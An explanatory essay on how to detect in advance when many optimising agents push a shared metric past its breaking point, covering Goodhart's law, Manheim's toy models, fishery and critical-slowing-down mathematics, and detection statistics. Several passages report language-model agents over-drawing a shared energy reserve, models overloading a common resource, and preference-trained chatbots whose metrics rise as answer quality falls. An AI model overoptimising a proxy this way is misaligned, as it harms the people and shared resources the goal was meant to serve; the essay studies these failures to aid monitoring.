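# Early-warning signals that a group of optimising agents is about to break the metric it pursues

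## What is group overoptimisation, and what would count as a warning of it?

Group overoptimisation is a failure in which several agents each raise a measured quantity by a harmless amount, but their combined effort pushes the system past the point where that quantity still reflects what anyone wanted. The agents may be people, companies or AI programs, and none of them need be careless or hostile. David Manheim named the failure in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Two existing methods might help detect that point in advance. Ecologists have looked for about two decades for statistical signs that a lake or a fishery is close to collapse, and some AI developers check a model's training score against a second measure not used in training. Direct tests on group overoptimisation are scarce, so much of the evidence is by analogy with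 related problems.

### A street full of electric cars

Home charging of electric cars is a small but complete example of the problem. Many electricity companies charge less for power when demand is low, hoping to spread the load. *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this idea with 202 cars in Alberta, Canada. Drivers of 70 cars earned 3.5 Canadian cents for each kilowatt-hour they charged at home during off-peak hours, from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Drivers of another 70 earned the same reward at any hour and let software choose when to charge. The remaining 62 cars were a control group, whose drivers got no reward.

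The metric (or proxy) is the quantity that agents try to raise, here the amount of charging done in cheap hours. It stands in for a goal that is harder to measure, here a grid that carries its load without strain. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the agents act to raise the metric, and combined pressure is the joint effect of all the agents.

One driver who waits from seven in the evening until ten to charge helps the grid. But the transformer at the end of the line often serves fewer than a dozen homes, and a home charger can draw 5 to 12 kilowatts, so a few cars starting together at ten can overload it. To measure this, the researchers assigned the cars in groups of ten to imaginary transformers, each with room for one to three chargers at a time. Among drivers paid to charge in the cheap hours, overloads fell by about 70% in the expensive hours, as intended, but rose by 133% in the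 cheap hours. Each period fills half the day, so total overload rose, with 0.96 kilowatt-hours per hour added in the cheap hours and 0.77 avoided in the expensive ones. The average maximum demand on a transformer was 24% higher than in the control group.

Where software staggered the charging, overloads in the expensive hours fell almost as far, by 66%, and did not rise in the cheap hours. So the damage came from many sensible choices coinciding. The transformers were hypothetical, but the arithmetic would be the same on a real street with that many electric cars.

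The breakdown point is the level of combined pressure beyond which raising the metric stops helping the goal or starts to harm it. On these streets it is two to four chargers running at once, depending on the transformer and the hour, so no single car can reach it.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control something. People now use "Goodhart's law" for almost any measure that stops being reliable once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the phrase covers, and Manheim's forum post *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* illustrates three of them with basketball.

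In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high metric also selects for errors that happen to raise it. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who is much shorter. In causal Goodhart, someone changes one of two correlated things without affecting the other, like a person who takes up basketball to grow taller. In adversarial Goodhart, another party with different aims exploits the metric, as in the (possibly legendary) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. In extremal Goodhart, the metric reaches values so unusual that the old relationship no longer holds, as with the height of Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, who needed leg braces to walk.

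Group overoptimisation is mostly a matter of the extremal variant, which comes in two forms. Manheim and Garrabrant call one of them model insufficiency. Somebody learned the relationship between metric and goal from ordinary cases and simplified it, for instance by fitting a straight line to a curve whose bend hardly showed in the data. Pressure on the metric then moves the system out to where the bend is large. The other form is a change in regime, where the relationship itself differs on the far side of some boundary, so that even a perfect description of the near side is no help. Their formula for it is short:

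G = M + x while M ≤ a, and G = M + y once M > a

Here G is the goal, M is the metric, a is the boundary, and x and y are two different offsets. One of the paper's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Anyone who uses the gauge to predict storm damage will do well up to that limit and badly above it.

The amount of harm past the boundary varies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes a weak form, in which the expected value of the goal stays below its maximum however high the metric climbs, from a strong form, in which it falls to its minimum. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that, given an imperfect proxy of modest complexity, an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can improve on the present state of affairs, while a sufficiently capable one causes catastrophe. This is a formal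 reason to expect a breakdown point somewhere between weak and strong optimisation. The result concerns a single optimiser, however, and weak agents can exert strong pressure as a group.

### Manheim's two toy models

Manheim classifies group overoptimisation as "accidental steering", in which several agents alter a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate. Two small models show how this happens.

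Model 1.1 is called "group overoptimization". Each agent i can move the metric by an amount αᵢ. Every αᵢ is smaller than a threshold a, so no agent can do harm alone, but their sum is larger than a. Up to the threshold, the metric and the goal are equal. Beyond it, the goal equals a minus the metric, so raising the metric further lowers the goal. Suppose a is 10 and each agent can add 4. Two agents bring both the metric and the goal to 8. A third brings the metric to 12, and the goal drops to 10 − 12 = −2.

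Model 1.2, "catastrophic threshold failure", takes away the shared metric. Each agent sees and raises only its own variable, so its metric is Mᵢ = xᵢ. The goal depends on everyone:

G = a + Σxᵢ while Σxᵢ ≤ T, and G = a − Σxᵢ once Σxᵢ > T

In this model, a is only a starting value, and T is the threshold. In this example, a = 0 and T = 10, and agents join one at a time, each holding its variable at 3.

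| Agents | Each agent's own metric | Sum of the variables | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | −12 |

When the fourth agent does exactly what the other three did, the goal falls by 21, but the column that the agents can see does not change. The goal can also fall without a fourth agent. If the original three each rise from 3 to 3.4, the sum becomes 10.2 and the goal −10.2, while every agent records a small improvement.

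Anyone who could see the total could easily fix the problem. With four agents, if one cut back from 3 to 1, the sum would fall to 10 and the goal would reach 10, its highest possible value. Manheim argues that the agents have no obvious way of finding this out, even when they are trying to cooperate, because none of them can see the others' variables. In Model 1.1 an onlooker could at least watch the shared metric climb towards a, but in Model 1.2 the danger depends on a sum that nobody tracks. Whether either model would give any statistical warning beforehand is a separate question, though the abruptness of the switch makes one seem less likely.

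Manheim gives two real examples. Fishing fleets in different regions each catch the local fish they can see, until the total catch passes a threshold and the whole population collapses, recovering only very slowly. Academics competing to publish keep finding new ways to relax their statistical methods, and together they weaken the rigour that publication was supposed to certify.

The research example may be more gradual than the formula suggests. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, simulated competitors who survive by their score on a proxy but also care somewhat about the real goal. The system drifted towards a fairly stable level of corruption, which depended on how much the proxy captured about the goal and how much the competitors cared about it. Some metrics may therefore degrade gradually, without a sudden collapse. A sudden collapse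 is a regime shift, a change in a system's behaviour that is large and fast compared with the change in pressure that caused it. The best-known warning methods assume that a regime shift is coming.

AI agents can produce the failure too. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of the same language model each manage one household, with all four households sharing a renewable energy reserve. Each copy was told to keep its own household supplied and could not talk to the others or see what they withdrew, much as in Model 1.2. The researchers held demand fixed and varied how quickly the reserve refilled. As long as demand did not exceed the fastest possible refill, copies of GPT, Gemini and Grok models all preserved the reserve. When demand was 20% above that rate, early requests averaged 1.21 times what the reserve could replace. Within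 five to seven rounds, the reserve fell below the level at which it refills fastest, which reduced the agents' own later supply. In a calculation under the same conditions, a planner serving the whole group kept the reserve going, so the depletion was avoidable.

Individual agents can score very well during such a failure. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven small language models compete for a resource that could serve only one of them at a time. The resource was overloaded in about 92% of rounds, yet the best-placed agents won about 84% of theirs. This rules out the agents' own results as a gauge of how the system is doing, although the failure here came from scarcity and did not follow a healthy period.

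### What would count as a warning

An early warning here means a measurable signal that someone can observe early enough to act before the breakdown, and that rarely appears when no breakdown follows.

A warning signal must be observable, which rules out quantities that can be defined but not measured in practice. In Model 1.2, the sum of the variables would show exactly how close the group is to the threshold T, for anyone who knew T. But someone would have to collect the values from every agent, and people often discover a threshold only by crossing it.

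A sign that appears only when the damage does is too late to count as a warning. *Turning back from the brink* (Biggs, Carpenter and Brock, 2009) found that its indicators of ecological collapse rose steeply only once the shift had begun, often too late for managers to avert it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a more hopeful example from the training of single AI models. In the runs it describes, the number of turns a model took per attempt became erratic about fifteen training steps before its score fell. An alarm set at roughly one and a half times the normal number of turns is easy to implement, and fifteen steps may be enough to halt a run. But that alarm predicts a falling score, and in group overoptimisation the score may never fall.

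A warning signal should be rare when no break is coming, and this is the requirement that enthusiasts for a new indicator most easily forget. Boettiger and Hastings complained in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) that proposed methods hardly ever came with rates of false alarms and missed events. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the usual signals but never undergo a sudden transition.

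When breakdowns are rare, even a detector that catches most of them can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that one monitored period in a hundred ends in a breakdown, and that a detector catches 90% of breakdowns but raises a false alarm in 5% of quiet periods. Over ten thousand periods it will catch 90 breakdowns and raise 495 false alarms, so only about 15% of its alarms are real. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more breakdowns. *Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease emergence* reports this trade-off for mumps. Outbreaks were so rare that the chosen threshold produced many false positives before the 2004 outbreak, enough that users might have stopped paying attention.

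Three candidate signals arguably meet the definition. The first is slower recovery, where the system takes increasingly long to return to normal after a small disturbance. The second is rising variance, where the system's ordinary fluctuations grow larger. The third is a widening proxy gap, where the metric diverges further from an independent measure of the goal.

Slower recovery and rising variance follow from the theory of critical slowing down, which describes how a stable state behaves as it approaches instability. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, caution that even where the theory applies, these signals indicate that an instability is approaching but not when it will occur or how large it will be.

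Detecting the proxy gap requires a held-out measure of the goal, one that the agents neither see nor earn rewards on. In research, where publications are the metric, the share of findings that other laboratories can reproduce would work. Braganza notes that such measures stay reliable as long as they play little part in the competition. Without one, the gap may go unnoticed. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), when chatbots are trained on human preferences, the curves that developers normally watch can all look healthy while the quality of the answers declines, and only a separate evaluation reveals the decline.

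The gap is the metric minus the held-out measure, so the subtraction makes sense only if both are on the same scale. If an exam is marked out of 100 and the check on it is marked out of 20, the gap will be large from the first day simply because the scales differ. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) therefore suggests also reporting how far the gap has moved from its starting value, and always reporting the two measures separately. The clearest sign of overoptimisation is a metric that rises while the held-out measure falls. The breakdown has already begun by then, so a useful warning would have to come from an earlier widening of the gap.

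Manheim's paper names and models group overoptimisation, but it does not consider any of these candidates or test a detector. Its remedies limit or redirect optimisation, for example by having an agent choose at random among its better options instead of always taking the best. Manheim doubts that limits of this kind protect against failures that arise from interaction, and calls such failures "likely to be surprising".

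## Why do some systems recover more slowly and fluctuate more before a sudden change?

Slower recovery and rising variance have the same cause, which physicists first described in magnets close to the temperature at which they lose their magnetism. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes credit Christian Wissel with applying the idea to systems such as animal populations. In *Lassen sich ökologische Instabilitäten Vorhersagen?* ("Can ecological instabilities be predicted?"), Wissel (1981) used a model of a harvested population that was simple enough to solve by hand. If several agents do the harvesting, it is also a small model of group overoptimisation.

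### A fishery with a limit

Let x be the stock of fish, as a fraction of the largest stock that the water can support. Without fishing, the stock grows by x(1 − x) per unit of time. Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed and slow again when the water is crowded. It peaks at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. If N agents together catch an amount H per unit of time, the stock changes at the rate

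dx/dt = x(1 − x) − H

The stock stays level when growth equals the catch. Setting dx/dt to zero gives two such levels:

x = (1 + √(1 − 4H)) / 2 and x = (1 − √(1 − 4H)) / 2

When H is 0.09, the two levels are 0.9 and 0.1. The upper level is stable, so the stock returns to it after a small disturbance. If a cold spring cuts the stock from 0.9 to 0.85, growth rises to 0.1275, which is more than the catch, and the stock recovers. The lower level is unstable. If the stock falls to 0.08, growth is only about 0.074, which is less than the catch, so the stock shrinks to nothing. At this catch, the stock normally stays far above 0.1, the level below which it collapses.

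As the catch H increases, the two levels move closer together until they meet at x = 0.5 when H reaches 0.25. Above that catch, growth cannot keep up at any level. This is a fold bifurcation, where a stable state meets an unstable one and both disappear, so the system jumps to another state, in this case an empty sea. Raising the catch from 0.249, which can in principle be sustained forever, to 0.251 eventually removes every fish.

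The sudden collapse happens because the catch stays fixed while the stock shrinks. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (Li, Liu and Tu, 2026) sets out the standard economic model of a fishery, in which fishers hold their effort fixed instead, so a smaller stock gives them a smaller catch. As effort grows, the stable stock declines in a straight line, while the long-run catch rises to a peak and then falls. The fishers could see that fall for themselves, but a fixed catch removes this feedback.

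Few real systems obey this equation, but the fold is common. According to *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a steady state typically disappears through a fold when a single pressure changes and the system has no special structure.

### Why recovery slows

The recovery rate measures how quickly a small disturbance dies away. To find it, write the stock as its stable level x* plus a small deviation y, and put that into the equation. The terms that balance at x* cancel, leaving

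dy/dt = (1 − 2x*)y − y²

For a small deviation, y² is negligible. At the stable level, 1 − 2x* equals −√(1 − 4H), so

dy/dt = −λy, where λ = √(1 − 4H)

The deviation shrinks exponentially at the recovery rate λ. At H = 0.09 the rate is 0.8, so a disturbance halves in 0.87 time units. At H = 0.24 the rate is 0.2 and halving takes about 3.5 time units, and at the fold the rate is zero.

The shape of the growth curve explains this. A depleted stock recovers because the remaining fish grow and breed faster when there are fewer of them. That response is strong when the stock is near 0.9, where the growth curve is steep. Near 0.5 the curve is almost flat, so losing some fish hardly changes growth and the stock recovers slowly.

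Critical slowing down is the increasingly slow recovery from small disturbances as a stable state nears the point where it loses stability. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, the review that made the idea widely known, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) note that it provably occurs in every continuous model that approaches a fold. In the models they cite, the slowing typically starts far from the threshold. They also point out that someone could measure recovery directly by timing the system's return after a disturbance small enough not to risk causing a collapse.

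Wissel also proposed a way to locate the threshold. Because λ is a square root, λ² = 1 − 4H, which falls in a straight line as H rises. Suppose an experimenter who doesn't know the limit measures recovery at catches of 0.09 and 0.16, and finds rates of 0.8 and 0.6. A line through the squares of those rates, 0.64 and 0.36, reaches zero at H = 0.25, which is the true limit, although the experimenter never went above 64% of it. Wissel suggested testing the method on rotifers, tiny aquatic animals that breed quickly in the laboratory, by removing a fixed number each day. Preliminary experiments later agreed well with the theory.

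This is more than most warning signals offer, since a rising trend alone doesn't show how far the system is from the threshold. But it requires knowing the pressure on the system at each measurement and measuring recovery accurately.

### Why fluctuations grow

Managers can rarely disturb a fishery on purpose, but weather and disease do it all the time. The signals most people use are therefore traces of slow recovery in ordinary fluctuations. The derivation, which *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives in full, adds random shocks to the equation for the deviation:

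dy/dt = −λy + random shocks

Suppose the shocks are independent of one another and add an amount σ² to the variance of y in each unit of time. Recovery meanwhile removes variance at the rate 2λ × variance. The factor of two appears because variance is a squared quantity, and the square of a shrinking deviation shrinks twice as fast. The variance settles where the two flows balance:

variance = σ² / (2λ)

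If a system's recovery slows to a quarter of its former rate, the effects of shocks of the same size accumulate until its variance is four times as large.

The other trace is lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and itself one time step earlier. After one time unit, a fraction e^(−λ) of today's deviation remains, and the rest of tomorrow's deviation comes from new shocks unrelated to today's. So

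lag-1 autocorrelation = e^(−λ)

Today's stock predicts tomorrow's poorly when recovery is fast, but as recovery slows, a stock that is low today will probably be low tomorrow too, and the autocorrelation approaches 1.

| Total catch H | Stable stock | Unstable stock | Recovery rate | Variance (multiples of σ²) | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
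| 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.50 | 0.82 |

From the first row to the last, variance rises fourfold and autocorrelation rises from 0.45 to 0.82. How much variance rises depends on how the shocks arrive. Scheffer and colleagues use a model with one shock per time step, where the variance is σ² / (1 − autocorrelation²). In that model, the same slowdown in recovery multiplies the variance by only 2.4.

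The stable stock also falls, from 0.9 to 0.6, but a stock of 0.6 signals danger only to someone who already knows that collapse comes at 0.5. The recovery rate has a known end point of zero in any system. Autocorrelation has a known end point of 1, though Scheffer and colleagues warn that measurement error lowers the observed value. Variance has no known end point, so only its trend is informative.

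### Eleven agents and one stock

Suppose each agent takes 0.024 per unit of time and agents join one by one. One agent fishing alone leaves the stock at about 0.98. Ten agents take 0.24, and the stock settles at 0.6. An eleventh brings the total to 0.264, more than the stock can ever replace, and the stock falls to zero.

The metric is the total catch, and the goal is a supply of fish that lasts. Each new agent adds the same amount to the catch, including the one that ruins the fishery. This is close to Manheim's Model 1.1 with a threshold of 0.25 and a contribution of 0.024 from each agent, except that the fish stock takes time to respond. According to the equation, eleven agents can keep landing a record total catch for about 17 time units before the fish run out.

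The eleventh agent also has little reason to hold back. Li and colleagues show that in games of this kind, each of N harvesters gets the whole benefit of taking more but bears only 1/N of the damage to the shared resource.

An observer tracking the recovery rate would have had some warning of the collapse. The rate is 0.95 with one agent, 0.72 with five, 0.48 with eight, 0.37 with nine and 0.20 with ten. An alarm set at half the unfished rate would have gone off at the eighth agent, three arrivals before the collapse. But much of the decline comes late. The rate falls by 0.47 as the second to eighth agents arrive, then by another 0.28 with the next two.

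That observer would have to be watching the stock. The agents decide the total catch, so it does not fluctuate with the weather, and its record shows no slow recovery. The same problem arises in more elaborate models. *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression* (2026) studies a fold in a system with one fast and one slow variable, where autocorrelation works as a warning only if the analyst picks the right variable. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) describes a system with a position and a velocity. As the system nears its threshold, the autocorrelation of the position approaches 1, while that of the velocity shows no slowing. This matters for group overoptimisation because the metric, which everybody already records, may be the wrong variable to watch.

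Delay also makes the damage hard to undo. If the eleventh agent leaves within about 12 time units, the stock is still above 0.4, the unstable level for ten agents, and it climbs back to 0.6. If the agent leaves later, the stock keeps falling, even though it was stable when the same ten agents fished it before. Once it falls to 0.3, three of the eleven must stop fishing to save it. This is hysteresis, in which a system does not return to its old state when the pressure returns to its old level.

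### Estimating the signals from a record

Real observers have a series of measurements but no equation. The usual procedure for them comes from Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), who demonstrated it on a simulated harvested stock in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*. Their equation differs slightly from the one above but also has a fold. They raised the harvesting pressure steadily over 1,000 time steps, and the stock collapsed at about step 970. This was roughly 14 steps after the pressure passed the theoretical threshold, because the stock takes time to fall.

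The analyst begins with evenly spaced measurements from before the collapse. Their spacing affects how easy it is to detect a rise in autocorrelation. In the fishery above, measurements 5 time units apart would have autocorrelations of 0.02 in the first row of the table and 0.37 in the last. Measurements 0.1 units apart would have autocorrelations of 0.92 and 0.98, a rise that a little measurement error could hide. Filling gaps by interpolation is also risky, because interpolated points are calculated from their neighbours and so add false correlation.

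The next step is to remove the trend. A stock that is slowly declining will show high variance and autocorrelation because its early values are all high and its late values all low. Dakos and colleagues drew a smooth curve through the data, averaging over a span of about 10% of the record, and kept only the differences from the curve. A curve that is too stiff leaves some of the trend in, while one that follows the data too closely also removes the slow fluctuations that the analyst hopes to detect. With very narrow smoothing, variance fell as their simulated stock approached collapse.

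The analyst then moves a rolling window of fixed length along the record, calculating the variance (or its square root, the standard deviation) and the lag-1 autocorrelation at each step. Dakos and colleagues used a window of 485 points, half the record. Short windows give noisy estimates, and Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes advise using at least 30 to 50 observations. If the window is long, it mixes old conditions with new, which makes a late rise in either measure harder to see.

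The last step is to test whether the two statistics are rising. The usual measure is Kendall's tau, which is the share of all pairs of values in a series in which the later value is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. It runs from −1 to 1. For the series 1, 3, 2, 4, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so tau is 0.67. In the simulated fishery, tau for autocorrelation was 0.94.

A high tau is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring windows share nearly all their data, so a chance rise lasts for many windows and looks like a trend. In *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022) simulated 400 fisheries in which the pressure never changed. A value of tau that exceeded 90% of the simulated values with windows of 5% of the record exceeded only 60% with windows of 50%. Half-length windows are still common. *Early-warning signals for infectious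 diseases with a social-media compartment* (2026) uses one and describes its choices as standard practice.

The remedy is to compare tau with what chance would produce. Dakos and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial records with the same general correlation structure but no approaching collapse. The probability of chance producing a rise at least as strong as the one observed was 0.001 or less for autocorrelation. For the standard deviation it was 0.073 with their chosen settings, above the conventional limit of 0.05. So one of the two main signals was inconclusive, even though the simulation was built to contain a collapse and had almost a thousand evenly spaced data points with no gaps, but some added measurement error. Chen and colleagues recommend a quicker test that needs no artificial records and corrects for the overlap between windows.

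### What the method assumes

For the slowing to be visible, the pressure must change slowly compared with the system's recovery. With ten agents, the stock takes 5 time units to undo about 63% of a disturbance. Each new agent also lowers the stable level, which drops from 0.68 to 0.60 when the tenth joins. If a new agent came every 2 time units, the stock would never settle, and its fluctuations would reflect several catches at once. The eleventh agent might arrive before any slowing had become visible.

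There must also be enough data between changes. This gets harder as a sudden change approaches, when the data matter most, because successive measurements become more alike and each adds less information. For estimating variance, 50 measurements at H = 0.09 provide about as much information as 33 independent ones. At H = 0.24 they provide only as much as about 10, which leaves the estimate uncertain by about 45% in either direction. A fourfold rise in variance would probably still be detectable, but a rise of a third, as between the first two rows of the table, could easily be missed.

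Chen and colleagues simulated 400 fisheries under slowly rising pressure and then thinned out the records. With 2,000 or more observations, tau was clearly more likely to be positive than negative. With 200 or fewer, it was about equally likely to be either. The test was hard because the pressure stopped at 1.1, well below the 2.6 at which collapse occurs, but an early warning is most useful when collapse is still that far off.

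Variance and autocorrelation need different amounts of data. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, a study of the ocean current system that carries warm water north, calculates that at the point where 50 years of data are enough to detect the rise in variance, detecting the rise in autocorrelation takes about 75.

Variance is a reliable warning only if the shocks stay the same size. If the weather becomes rougher and σ² doubles, the variance of the stock also doubles, even though the system is no less stable. Autocorrelation does not change, because its formula does not include σ², which is a good reason to look for a rise in both. Occasional enormous shocks are a bigger problem. *Early warning signs of critical transitions* (2023) examines shocks so heavy-tailed that the variance has no finite value. The measured variance may then keep rising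 as measurement continues, even under constant pressure.

The formulas hold only if shocks are small as well as steady, because they ignore the y² term and therefore the unstable stock level, below which the stock collapses. With σ = 0.05, the stable stock lies about 20 standard deviations above the unstable one at H = 0.09. At H = 0.24 the distance is only about 2.5 standard deviations, because the two levels are closer together and the fluctuations are larger. A run of bad seasons could then collapse the stock even without an eleventh agent, so ten agents are safe only if shocks are small.

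The collapse comes below the theoretical limit by an amount that depends on the strength of the noise and the length of the wait. Wissel (1983), in *Die Beschreibung von Ökosystemen unter zufälligen Einflüssen* ("The description of ecosystems under random influences"), calculated this amount for a fixed catch. For laboratory rotifers whose numbers varied by about 15%, watched for less than 60 days, it should be less than 2%. Stronger noise lowers the point of collapse considerably, and so does a longer wait when the noise is strong.

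Finally, there has to be a fold or something like it ahead. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* points out that the foundational work often assumed this without stating it. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, add that the underlying approximation fails when a large random shock or a very fast change in pressure causes the jump, and some metrics break down with no fold at all. Scheffer and colleagues note that recovery can also slow, though less markedly, before a steep but continuous change with no cliff. A rise in both statistics is therefore evidence of slower recovery, but to conclude that the system is about to collapse, an observer also needs some reason to think that a cliff is there.

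## Which metric breakdowns would give no statistical warning?

Manheim's two toy models, unlike the fishery, give no warning. In Model 1.1, the metric and the goal are the same number up to the threshold, so the proxy gap is zero until breakdown. In Model 1.2 with a = 0, the goal equals the sum of the agents' metrics until that sum passes T. Recovery cannot slow down either, because the goal depends only on what the agents are doing now. If one agent deviates for a day, the effect lasts a day, however close the system is to its threshold.

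In Model 1.2, adding an agent increases the variance of the goal, but this increase gives no information about the threshold T. If each agent holds its variable near 2, with independent fluctuations that have a standard deviation of 0.3, the goal's standard deviation is 0.52 with three agents and 0.60 with four. The increase would be the same if T were 10,000 instead of 10.

Noise does produce one clue when the total is close to 10. If the total averages 9.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, it exceeds 10 in about 16% of periods, and in those periods the goal drops from nearly +10 to below −10. At an average of 9, this happens in about 2% of periods. Ecologists call these brief visits to another state flickering, and Fang and colleagues list it among the indicators that might help where slowing down does not. Flickering is useful only if someone measures the goal directly and the damage reverses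 when the total falls back. In Manheim's fishing example, the damage would last for years.

An earlier warning is possible only if something changes before the threshold. This could happen because feedback weakens the system's recovery, as in the fishery, or because the system's parts vary.

### Ten thresholds instead of one

Suppose the same load falls on each of ten sub-systems, such as ten streets with different transformers. Their thresholds run from 8 to 12.5 in steps of 0.5, and each fails when the load reaches its threshold. At a load of 10.2, five have failed. If each agent adds 0.5 to the load, the sixteenth agent causes the first failure, at a load of 8, and the twenty-first causes the sixth, leaving only a minority working. If all ten streets instead had the average threshold of 10.25, the twenty-first agent would cause all ten to fail at once, with no failures before that.

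This warning comes only after the first street has lost power. Someone also has to record failures street by street, because one failure in ten may be hard to spot in an overall average. And the thresholds must be far apart compared with what each agent adds. If they all lay between 10.05 and 10.5, the twenty-first agent would again take the system from no failures to ten.

Failures must also stay local. Suppose instead that the ten sub-systems share a fixed total load of 80, so that when one fails the others carry its share. Each starts with a load of 8. When the first fails, the other nine carry 8.9 each, which is too much for the second. The remaining eight then carry 10 each, and three more fail. The last five then carry 16 each and fail too. The thresholds are as varied as before, but the first failure now leads to all the others.

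Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, describe a similar case in models of dryland vegetation. Once rainfall passes a certain value, a collapse in one place spreads to its neighbours and eventually to the whole landscape. That value may be far from the one at which a single patch would collapse on its own, so the landscape can be lost without slowing beforehand.

### Shocks, noise and speed

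A system with feedback can also break down without passing through a fold. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) sorts sudden changes by cause. A stable state may disappear, as it does at a fold. Random fluctuations may push the system out of a state that is still stable (noise-induced tipping), or conditions may change faster than the system can follow (rate-induced tipping). Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes add a single large shock as a separate cause.

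The simplest breakdown without warning is one caused by a sudden shock. In the fishery with a catch of 0.09, the stock stands at 0.9 and recovers quickly. A disease that killed nine fish in ten would leave 0.09, just below the level from which the stock can recover. The fishery would collapse, though its statistics would have looked healthy until the outbreak. Slower recovery can still precede a collapse caused by a shock, because a smaller shock is enough to collapse a weakened system. At a catch of 0.24, losing slightly more than a third of the fish would be enough.

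An unlucky run of ordinary fluctuations can have the same effect. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2015) uses a standard model in which the average wait before noise tips the system is about π × e^(4/(3D)), where D is the strength of the noise. The wait is about 1.9 million time units when D is 0.1 and about 2,500 when D is 0.2. In both cases the system's recovery rate stays constant throughout, so there is no change for the usual signals to detect. The simulations in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* likewise gave no consistent signal when the noise was strong but constant.

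The abrupt climate changes of the last ice age may be a real example. Ditlevsen and Johnsen examined 25 of them in ice-core records, found no sign of slowing beforehand, and concluded that the climate's internal noise had caused them. Boettiger and colleagues note that a later analysis reached a different conclusion.

Chance escapes can look predictable in hindsight. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated a system whose conditions never changed and picked out the rare runs that happened to collapse. They found that those runs were more likely than the others to show rising variance or autocorrelation, probably because a run that ends in an escape must include an unusually long excursion towards the edge. A historical study that starts from known collapses therefore risks crediting the signals with predicting collapses that happened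 by chance.

Growing noise, like the rougher weather in the fishery, raises variance but not autocorrelation. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes count this as a false alarm because no bifurcation is near. That seems too strict for someone who wants to know about danger, since doubling the noise in the formula above cuts the average time to escape by a factor of almost 800. The distinction still matters for choosing a response, because the remedy might be to reduce the disturbances. Variance can also rise for a harmless reason, such as a change of measuring instrument.

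Pressure that rises too fast can break a system that would have withstood the same pressure if it had built up slowly. Ashwin and colleagues give a simple rule for when this happens. If the stable state moves at speed r and the system recovers at rate λ, the system lags behind by r/λ, and it tips when this lag exceeds some distance R. Suppose an exam board closes half the open loopholes in its exam each month, and the exam stays meaningful with up to 10 open. If teachers find four new loopholes a month, the number open settles at eight. If they find six a month, the number rises towards twelve and passes the limit, even if no single teacher finds more than one.

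In this simple model the recovery rate never changes, so there is no slowing to detect, although the board could count open loopholes. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes state that rate-induced tipping gives no such signal in general, but Ritchie and Sieber found an exception. They compare the system to a ball in a bowl. Before a fold, the bowl gradually flattens. In their rate-induced case, the bowl keeps its shape but slides sideways, and the ball lags behind, up the side, where the pull back towards the bottom is weaker.

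In their example, the bowl slid at slightly less than the critical speed, so only noise could tip the ball out. Autocorrelation had barely begun to rise when the bowl was moving fastest, and variance rose later still. Both rose before the ball was most likely to escape, about 1.5 time units after the bowl's peak speed. That interval is short, only about three times the 0.5 time units a disturbance in the resting system takes to fade by 63%. Ritchie and Sieber calculated the signals from the probabilities of all possible runs, but someone with a single record and a rolling window would probably notice nothing in time.

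A warning is more likely if the speed itself increases gradually. Ashwin and colleagues show that, for an observer moving with the bowl, steady sliding is equivalent to an ordinary fold in which speed plays the role of pressure. In the same model, the recovery rate has halved by the time the speed reaches three-quarters of its critical value. So a group might give some warning if its pressure accelerates slowly, but would not if it doubled in size overnight. Signals that do exist are also less useful at higher speeds. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) reports that the time between warning and transition shrinks as an inverse power of the speed at which the pressure rises.

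### Signals that fall, and signals that mean nothing

In some systems, the usual signals move in the wrong direction. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) considers a ball in a bowl that becomes narrower but no shallower. The sides get steeper, so the ball returns faster and strays less, but the edge is also closer. If the width halves, variance falls to a quarter, and the ball becomes as likely to escape within one month as it previously was within four.

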